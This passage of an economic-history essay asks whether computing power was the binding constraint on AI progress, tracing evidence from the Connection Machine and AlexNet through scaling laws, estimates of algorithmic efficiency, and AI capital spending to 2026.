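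During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec himself tried half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on one of the company's computers, which had 4,096 processors. The program had to keep matching up two separate grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing messages that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He told Hanson that other users had the same trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use. Evett, Spector and Hendler (1989), in *Knowledge representation on the connection machine*, had already remarked on how little AI research people were doing on the Connection Machine, which was designed largely for that purpose.

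The idle machines are only weak evidence that computing power was not the binding constraint. Idleness would normally be strong evidence, but most of the machine's nominal speed was useless for irregular problems like Moravec's. The relevant evidence is how researchers fared when their problem suited the machine.

Geller wanted a program to answer questions like "Is a cheetah an animal?" without following a chain of links from cheetah to mammal to animal. He borrowed a method that gives every concept a pair of numbers. If cheetah has the pair 7–7 and animal has 3–9, the cheetah's range lies inside the animal's, so a single comparison gives the answer. Adding a new concept means renumbering many others, which is slow on an ordinary computer, but a Connection Machine can add 1 to thousands of numbers in one step. This soon worked for simple hierarchies, in which each concept has one parent.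 In hierarchies where a concept can have several parents, pairs disappeared and others appeared unexpectedly. The hardware had removed the speed problem, but correcting the method took five years and a doctoral thesis.

The machine's clearest success was in classifying census returns. The US Census Bureau had to sort about 22 million people's descriptions of their jobs into 232 industries and 504 occupations, which would have cost about $15 million if clerks did it all. The bureau's expert system for the task had taken 192 person-months to build. In *Trading MIPS and Memory*, Creecy and Masand (1992) described a program that took four person-months. It compared each new answer with 132,247 that clerks had already classified and copied the codes of the closest matches. It could handle about 60% of the returns as accurately as clerks, compared with 47% for the expert system.

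Computing power replaced nearly sixteen years of skilled labour and gave a better result. But this was possible only because the Bureau had paid clerks to classify each of those answers three times and experts to review them. The four person-months don't include that work. Creecy had tried a similar statistical approach earlier, without a Connection Machine, and it had done worse than the expert system. The better result therefore depended on both a fast machine and labelled answers for it to compare.

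People tried neural networks on the Connection Machine, but one of its builders recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that it was still "thousands of times too slow" for the networks to work well.

### How neural networks came back

Neural networks are the best case for the binding-constraint claim because their main training algorithm, backpropagation, is old. Several people invented it independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. The algorithm works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the output error.

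Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues say in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Networks with many layers learned badly, partly because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through them. With the standard unit of the time, each layer multiplies the signal by at most a quarter, before counting the weights, so after ten layers it can be a million times weaker and the early layers hardly learn. Support vector machines, a rival method, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results.

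Researchers solved this problem in stages, mostly with new methods. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for networks that process sequences such as speech. It carries information forward mainly by addition, so the error signal can survive many steps. In 2006 Hinton's group began training networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation. By 2009 this method had cut the best error rate on a standard speech test from 24.4% to 23.0%.

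Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined why networks with random starting weights did so poorly. They found that the usual S-shaped unit was partly to blame, and proposed a way to choose starting weights that made training substantially faster. Other researchers switched to rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. Networks with these units train several times faster than networks with S-shaped ones.

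A programmer could have used any of these methods on a 1990 workstation. But finding out that they worked on large networks required faster computers, for the same reasons that apply to chess programs.

Graphics processors perform many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, but until 2007 programmers had to express those calculations as drawing tasks. That year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language for its cards. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported using CUDA to train networks 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The published networks listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. The paper measured speed but did not show that the larger networks performed better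 on any task.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues did test this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used ordinary backpropagation, without layer-by-layer training or a special architecture, on 60,000 handwritten digits that researchers had used since 1998. They distorted the digits slightly before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network, with 12 million weights, misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits after 114.5 hours of training on a graphics card. The card made training 40 times faster, so the same run would have taken over six months on an ordinary processor in 2010. They estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on these digits, so the run would have taken about ten years then.

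The previous records, from more complicated methods, were 39 and 40 misread digits. A difference of four or five in 10,000 could easily be luck, so the record means little. A fairer comparison is a plain network from 2003 with one layer of 800 hidden units, which misread 70. The larger networks halved that error with essentially the same algorithm. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reduced the number of misread digits to 31 by combining several networks.

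"Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Its results support that claim for one small task, in which distorted copies of the training images can make up for a lack of data. Even there, more computation did not always help. A network with nine hidden layers trained for 108 hours and misread 44 digits, while one with four hidden layers trained for 67 hours and misread 41.

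### Taking AlexNet apart

AlexNet combined the new methods, graphics cards and a large set of labelled pictures in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at the object in each photograph, out of 1,000 possibilities. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton measured the effect of several of AlexNet's parts in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their original paper with a new prologue.

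| Part | Kind | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | hardware | training on one ordinary processor takes over a year, not five to six days |
| Second graphics card | hardware | a network with half as many units in its image-processing layers has an error rate 1.2 points higher |
| Rectified linear units | method | training takes perhaps six times as long, or about a month |
| Adjusting each unit's signal to its neighbours' | method | the error rate is 1.2 points higher |
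| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of pictures | method, in place of data | the network memorises its training pictures |
| 1.2 million labelled photographs | data | most earlier collections had tens of thousands |

Both figures are rough, because the first row assumes that each card gave the 40-fold gain that Cireşan and colleagues measured, and the sixfold figure for rectified linear units comes from a smaller network. But they are in the same unit, and by that measure the graphics cards contributed more than the best single change of method. The cards also cost only a few hundred dollars each, although Krizhevsky first had to write efficient software for them.

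The victory can't be divided into a share for each cause, because the causes depended on one another. All the other teams had the same 1.2 million photographs and could have bought the same cards. According to Hinton's 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, the leading rivals used hand-designed features and had error rates between 26% and 30%. Data alone had not been enough, and a faster computer would have helped these teams less than it helped the winner, because their programs had few settings to learn.

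### What Hinton thought had gone wrong

In the same slides, Hinton listed four reasons backpropagation had disappointed people after 1986: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they had used the wrong type of unit. Hinton and colleagues estimated smaller shortages for the 1990s, when they said computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small.

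The figure for computers is about right. LeCun's 1989 workstation did about 250,000 useful operations a second, and AlexNet's two graphics cards did about 10^12, which is four million times as many. The figure for data looks high, since AlexNet had only 165 times as many labelled images as LeCun's network.

Hinton was well placed to judge why neural networks had failed, but he was not neutral. He had worked on them for decades, so he had reason to blame a shortage of computers and data rather than a flaw in the idea. Yet half of his list is mistakes that he and his colleagues made, which makes it more credible. The list also shows how hard a constraint can be to recognise at the time. In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random weights. A researcher who saw a deep network fail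 in 1995 could not tell whether it needed a better idea or a million times more computation.

### Trends that rise together

Moravec's evidence after 1990 consists of two rising curves, but many other things were increasing too. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. The number of researchers and the amount of digital text and pictures were growing.

Such curves can't settle the question, because different explanations can fit them equally well. Suppose that the growth of AI's ability is a × (growth of compute) + b × (growth of data), where a and b measure how much each input matters. Compute doubles every year, while data and ability both double every two years. Then a = 1/2 and b = 0 fits the record perfectly, with all the progress coming from compute, but so does a = 0 and b = 1, with all of it coming from data. Only a break in one of the trends could help to choose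 between them, since more years of the same steady growth would fit both.

The arrival of graphics processors was such a break. The video game market had funded their development, so their timing had little to do with progress in AI. Within about three years, researchers who knew how to program them could run their work 10 to 70 times faster, while the handwritten digits and the basic algorithm stayed the same. This makes the results of 2009 and 2010 much better evidence about cause than Moravec's curves.

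A further difficulty is that hardware affects which methods people develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software rather than because they are better. Ordinary processors handle one instruction after another and constantly fetch data from memory. This suits logical rules but slows the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. LISP and Prolog, AI researchers' favourite programming languages until the mid-1990s, were also designed for logic. Hooker thinks this helps to explain why rule-based AI dominated from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and why progress on neural networks was delayed by decades.

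If Hooker is right, nobody can cleanly separate methods from compute in the history of AI. Some methods were missing in 1995 because few people worked on neural networks, and few people did because their computers were bad at running them. Her argument also shifts attention from the amount of computing power to its type. In 2012 Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 16,000 processor cores for three days to train a network on internet images (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). By her account, another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

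Hooker overstates the case when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun did it in 1989. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware by creating a market for new chips. Before 2012, however, the AI market was too small to have that influence, and most attempts to sell special machines for AI failed.

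### The four tests in three periods

Between 1960 and 1990, some researchers would clearly have gained from faster machines. Moravec identified an improvement to his vehicle that required a faster computer. Vision groups spent about five years at a time building special hardware, and ordinary computers had usually caught up by the time it worked. Programs that needed little computation, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts player and the early expert systems, did better than those that needed a lot. This evidence suggests that computing power was scarce, at least for anyone working with images or sound.

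For AI as a whole, the case that computing power was the binding constraint is weaker when judged by what happened when people got more of it. Governments spent heavily on automatic translation in the 1960s, but by Moravec's account the gap in computing power was too large for even this to close. If so, somewhat more computing power would have achieved very little, so it was not a binding constraint as defined here. Geller's five years support the same conclusion. Computing power was probably the binding constraint in vision and speech, but the evidence suggests that for AI as a whole it was methods.

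Between 1990 and 2008, reading and speech programs improved as computers sped up, and they increasingly learned from examples instead of following rules people had written. This fits the claim that computing power was the binding constraint, but the programs needed the examples as much as the speed. Raina and colleagues cited work on spelling correction and language modelling in which simple programs beat sophisticated ones because the simple ones could learn from far more text. A researcher in those fields would have gained from more data and enough computing power to use it.

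Whether computing power held back deep networks is harder to judge, because few people were still working on them who could have complained of a shortage. Users of support vector machines had chosen a method that suited their computers, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that computing power was sufficient. With a much faster computer, someone could probably have matched the digit results of 2010 a decade earlier. Speed alone would not have been enough for photographs, because nobody had labelled a million of them. Compute and labelled data seem to have been about equally limiting in this period, as at the point in the worked example where more of one is useless without more of the other. The widespread belief that deep networks couldn't work was a third obstacle, which would have taken few resources to remove if anybody had known how.

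For neural networks from 2009 to 2012, the claim passes all the tests that apply. Researchers were cutting down their models and data to finish training in a reasonable time, and *Building high level features* attributed weaker results to this. Error rates fell when researchers got graphics processors. They wrote elaborate code to get more computation out of each card, and Krizhevsky split his network in two because it wouldn't fit on one. The test of which systems do best with the least computing power is less useful here, because the constraint was loosening. As more computing power became available, the hand-designed systems that had needed little of it lost their lead.

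Labelled data was almost as limiting as computing power. Without ImageNet, whose contest began in 2010, there would have been much less data for training networks on the cards. Researchers were also trying to get round the shortage of labels by distorting images or learning from unlabelled ones. But by 2012 ImageNet's photographs were available to every team, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on their network's size were the memory on their cards and their patience with training times. They expected better results from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". For image recognition in these years, computing power was the binding constraint, specifically cheap processors that suited neural networks. Comparable evidence is lacking for the rest of AI, most of which had not yet adopted neural networks.

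## Was computing power the binding constraint after 2012?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. This growth let researchers measure how much extra compute improves models. They train language models of many sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each one predicts, and fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. The formula can be used to calculate how much a model would gain from more compute, which Moravec could only judge from his own experience.

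Scaling laws usually predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token of a text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.052, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That is a small improvement for so much extra compute, but it is regular enough for a company to estimate before paying for the computers.

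### How GPT-3 divided its compute

A developer can spend compute on a bigger model or on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave each of these its own term:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text, since nobody can predict every next word. The parameter term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from experiments. Training compute is about 6ND, which gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3.

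Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to over 400 models. It is called the Chinchilla law, after a larger model they trained based on their findings. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered data for about 240 of the models from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and got different constants. A DeepMind researcher then confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used.

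Chinchilla fit: L = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Corrected fit: L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.4/D^0.3658

Putting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens into the two formulas gives:

| | Chinchilla fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Data term | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| Best division of the same compute | 31 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 53 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
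| Loss with that division | 1.940 | 1.992 |
| Compute needed for GPT-3's loss, if well divided | 42% of what OpenAI used | 61% of what OpenAI used |

For GPT-3, the data term is 3.5 times the parameter term in the Chinchilla fit and 2.2 times in the corrected one. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a times the parameter term equals b times the data term, because shifting a little compute between parameters and data then lowers one term as much as it raises the other. The best ratio is therefore about 1.2 for the Chinchilla fit and just under 1 for the corrected fit. GPT-3's ratios were far above these, so OpenAI had made the model too big for the amount of text it learned from.

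According to the corrected fit, doubling GPT-3's parameters, and with them its compute, would have lowered its loss by 0.013. Dividing the original compute optimally between parameters and training data would have lowered it by 0.016. Knowing the right division would therefore have helped about as much as having 1.6 times the compute, which was four months of compute growth at the pace of the time.

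Compute was still a constraint. Doubling it and dividing it well would have lowered the loss by 0.037, more than twice the gain from the better division alone. Training on more tokens also takes compute, so the large data term doesn't mean that OpenAI was short of text. Text would have been the limit only if OpenAI couldn't find a trillion tokens, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion two years later.

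If text had really been limited to 300 billion tokens with no rereading, the formula predicts that unlimited compute could have lowered GPT-3's loss by only 0.06, because even an infinitely large model would keep the whole data term. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and text is about 0.7, low enough for either to become a bottleneck.

None of this compares compute with methods, because the formula has no term for methods. Its constants describe one family of models trained on one collection of text, and a better design or cleaner text would change them. The formula also predicts loss, which is only loosely related to whether a model can do a task such as repairing a program. The form of the formula isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds on one large set of training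 runs, though it barely helped with the farthest extrapolations.

### Sharing the credit

If researchers measure methods by the compute they save, they can divide the growth of effective compute between better methods and greater use of compute. Effective compute is efficiency multiplied by the compute actually used, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those two factors, and researchers can assign each factor a share of the growth.

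Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The compute used for notable models grew fourfold a year, or about 16,000-fold over those seven years, so methods would account for a little over a quarter of the combined growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Compute rose about ten-million-fold over that period, so methods would account for nearly 40% of the combined growth in language models.

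These studies define efficiency as whatever improvement the growth of compute doesn't explain, so it includes gains from better training text and any error in the estimates of compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed the field and criticized his own earlier paper for assuming that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate of efficiency up to nine times slower. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's rough best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

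Estimates that agree can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates measure different things, though all show the required compute halving every six to eight months. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han measured the effects of better training text and better model design separately. They took one publicly known model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in text over those six years was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and the improvement in model design to using 3.7 times.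 Together they were equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, far less than their product of 44.

Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". Large training runs tend to break down, for instance when the error signal explodes or memory runs out, and much of the research went into preventing this. Such work saves no compute in a small experiment. Patel and Han also suspect that carefully filtered text matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from nearly everything.

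### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7. Generous allowances for better training text and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, still almost 300 times too small to explain the full gain.

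Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. An LSTM reads a text one token after another, while a Transformer, which replaced it from 2017, processes all the tokens of a passage at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 2023 levels of compute and got a 352-fold gain from the early Transformers alone.

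Learning how to divide compute between parameters and text added a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions may therefore have come from two, which became more valuable as computing power grew.

If that is right, there is no one correct way to divide the credit between compute and better methods. Suppose a new method is worth ten times the compute at 10^18 FLOP and a hundred times at 10^22. A laboratory starts with the old method at 10^18 and ends with the new one at 10^22. The old method would need 10^24 FLOP to match the final result, so effective compute has grown a millionfold.

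| Order of the changes | Credit to the method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| New method first, then more compute | 10 | 100,000 |
| More compute first, then new method | 100 | 10,000 |

The factors in each row multiply to a million, and both rows describe the same start and finish. A factor of ten exists only because the laboratory had both the method and the compute, so assigning it to either one is an accounting choice. Which old method is used for comparison matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recent models gain 63% in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

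This conclusion rests on thin evidence. As Epoch AI points out in its review, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate for 10^23 extends them by more than five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had tested their own data for changes in the steepness of scaling and judged them negligible. Nobody had tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The effect could also have a historical cause. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers found methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them. With fixed compute, they might have looked for methods that work well on small computers.

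### Compute for experiments

Laboratories also need compute to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training. If some ideas pay off only at scale, researchers need large experiments to recognise them.

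Researchers who design better experiments might manage with fewer of them. For Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far they can, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time. If firms respond by buying much more compute per employee, the two must be easy to substitute:

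ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage, r the price of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution. This gave 2.58, a high value. Their other model counts experiments close in size to the largest models. Each of those became more expensive, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper, and the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

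The data can't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. You's figure, which uses a broader definition, implies that it was about nine times training compute. Getting the level of this ratio wrong wouldn't change the estimated slope, but holding the ratio constant also holds the number of full-size experiments constant. The model with the elasticity near zero therefore estimates the effect of a number that doesn't vary in its data. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, called the findings inconclusive.

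That paper suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute. Some newer models do not address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments in order to study when AI can replace human researchers.

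METR has some direct evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. By its estimate, human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per attempt. On this task, more compute without better ideas soon produced very little further gain. However, the task is small and heavily optimised, so it may be weak evidence about research at the scale of the largest models.

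### From 2012 to 2019

Graphics processors' speed per dollar rose by about a third each year in this period, according to Epoch AI's long-run estimate, while the compute used to train notable models rose at least fourfold each year. Most of the difference must have come from developers spending more on each model, which suggests that compute had a high shadow price. Developers also economised on compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities using 3% as much training compute, according to Epoch AI.

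The case that computing power was the binding constraint is strongest in image recognition, where neural networks already worked and labelled photographs were available. In language, methods also limited progress. The invention of the Transformer made extra computing power more valuable, because a larger computer helped a Transformer more than it helped an LSTM.

Many developers could also have bought far more compute than they did. GPT-3 used roughly 350 times as much compute in 2020 as GPT-2 had a year earlier, and chips had improved far less than that. At GPT-2's cost per operation, GPT-3 would have cost about $15 million, which a large technology company could easily have paid in 2018, but few people then had good reason to think the money would be well spent. By the end of the decade, compute was probably the binding constraint on language models, in the sense that an extra million dollars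 would have achieved more if spent on compute than on anything else. Compute was scarce largely because few people had believed that more of it would be worth buying.

### From 2020 to 2023

Scaling laws changed that belief, and compute passes the four tests most clearly in these years. GPT-4 took more than sixty times the training compute of GPT-3. The best-known improvement in method from the period, Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data, was equivalent to about doubling the compute at GPT-3's size. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gains usually credited to algorithms, and he describes 2022 to 2024 as mainly a time of larger models and more data.

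ChatGPT's success brought in money, which companies spent on chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. The number of staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year.

Under Hausmann's test, if a resource is the binding constraint, those who need little of it should do best where it is scarce. Computing power fits this test if one looks at where each kind of research took place. The largest models came from a few companies that could afford them, while university researchers did more of the work that fits on small computers. But methods and data also mattered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Those five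 years of progress required no extra compute in the final training run, although many of the experiments behind that progress needed large computers.

### From 2024 to 2026

Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text, seemed to reach its limits first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and widespread disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI improved its models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and made 18 months of progress through training after pretraining.

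Better methods seem to have helped far more than extra compute here, though part of the trouble was that OpenAI had technical problems with pretraining, which SemiAnalysis says it has since fixed. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing that compute at the same rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance, so earlier spending on compute helped make the new method possible.

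By 2026 companies were spending so much on computers that it is hard to explain unless they valued them very highly. In the *Fortune* article *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up the year's planned capital spending: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total is up to $828 billion, mainly for data centres, chips and other equipment. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in. Anthropic, which mostly rents its computers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

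Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, reports that demand still exceeds supply. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Juniewicz and You estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortage in 2025 was of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves.

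Better use of chips offsets some of the shortage. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. If compute is scarce, a laboratory that needs less of it should do well.

### Electricity, data and practice tasks

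AI computers draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Shortages of electricity and building permits can limit AI, but they do so by making compute scarce. They therefore support the claim that compute is the binding constraint, although cheaper chips would not solve the problem.

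Data is also a serious candidate for the binding constraint. Laboratories pay for expert answers and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result, such as a faulty program and tests that the repaired version must pass. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. A laboratory with plenty of chips but no good tasks would have little to train on. More chips help produce more tasks if models can write and check them, but that is much harder for work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

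Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It forecast that data shortages would slow the acceleration of AI but not stop it. Firms publish too little about their spending on data for anyone to compare the value of an extra dollar spent on data with one spent on chips.

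### What spending can reveal

Compute can be the largest expense without being the binding constraint, because a firm that spends its money well buys each input until the last dollar spent on it achieves as much as the last dollar spent on any other. Suppose that a laboratory spends $2 million on computers and $1 million on researchers, and that this is the best possible split. In the simplest case, 1% more compute then raises its research output by two-thirds of a per cent, and 1% more researchers raise it by one-third. An extra $10,000 buys either 0.5% more compute or 1% more researchers, and output rises by a third of a per cent either way.

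So a large budget for computers shows that compute matters a great deal in total, but not that the next dollar should go there. Compute can be binding for such a firm only if something prevents it from buying as much as it wants at the going price. The chip shortage is therefore better evidence of a binding constraint than the $828 billion. But experienced researchers are also hard to hire quickly, and there is no comparable measure of how many more the laboratories would take on.

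Firms can misjudge what limits them, too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with too many parameters on too little text for the compute it used, because the best scaling law of the time recommended it. An economist studying that decision in 2020 would have learned what OpenAI believed and repeated its mistake. Today's spending could reflect a similar error about the value of compute overall.

Much of the money also has purposes other than better AI. Companies need data centres to serve existing customers, and many of the chips belong to users other than the frontier labs (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*). Rivalry also plays a part. In January an analyst at Wells Fargo, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the spending "an AI arms race", and a company may buy chips mainly because it fears what a competitor would do with them. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost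 more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors had doubts about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. But shareholders care about profit, and an unprofitable investment can still produce better AI.

Compute and methods have become even harder to separate since OpenAI and other laboratories began using AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of its spending on chips now pays for work that programmers used to do, so additional spending on computers partly goes toward improving methods.

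From 2024 to 2026, compute was most clearly the binding constraint in work that a computer can score, such as programming and mathematics, because laboratories could use more chips to give models more practice and make them better. Models still do worse at work that depends on judgement, where a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones seems to be scarcer than compute.
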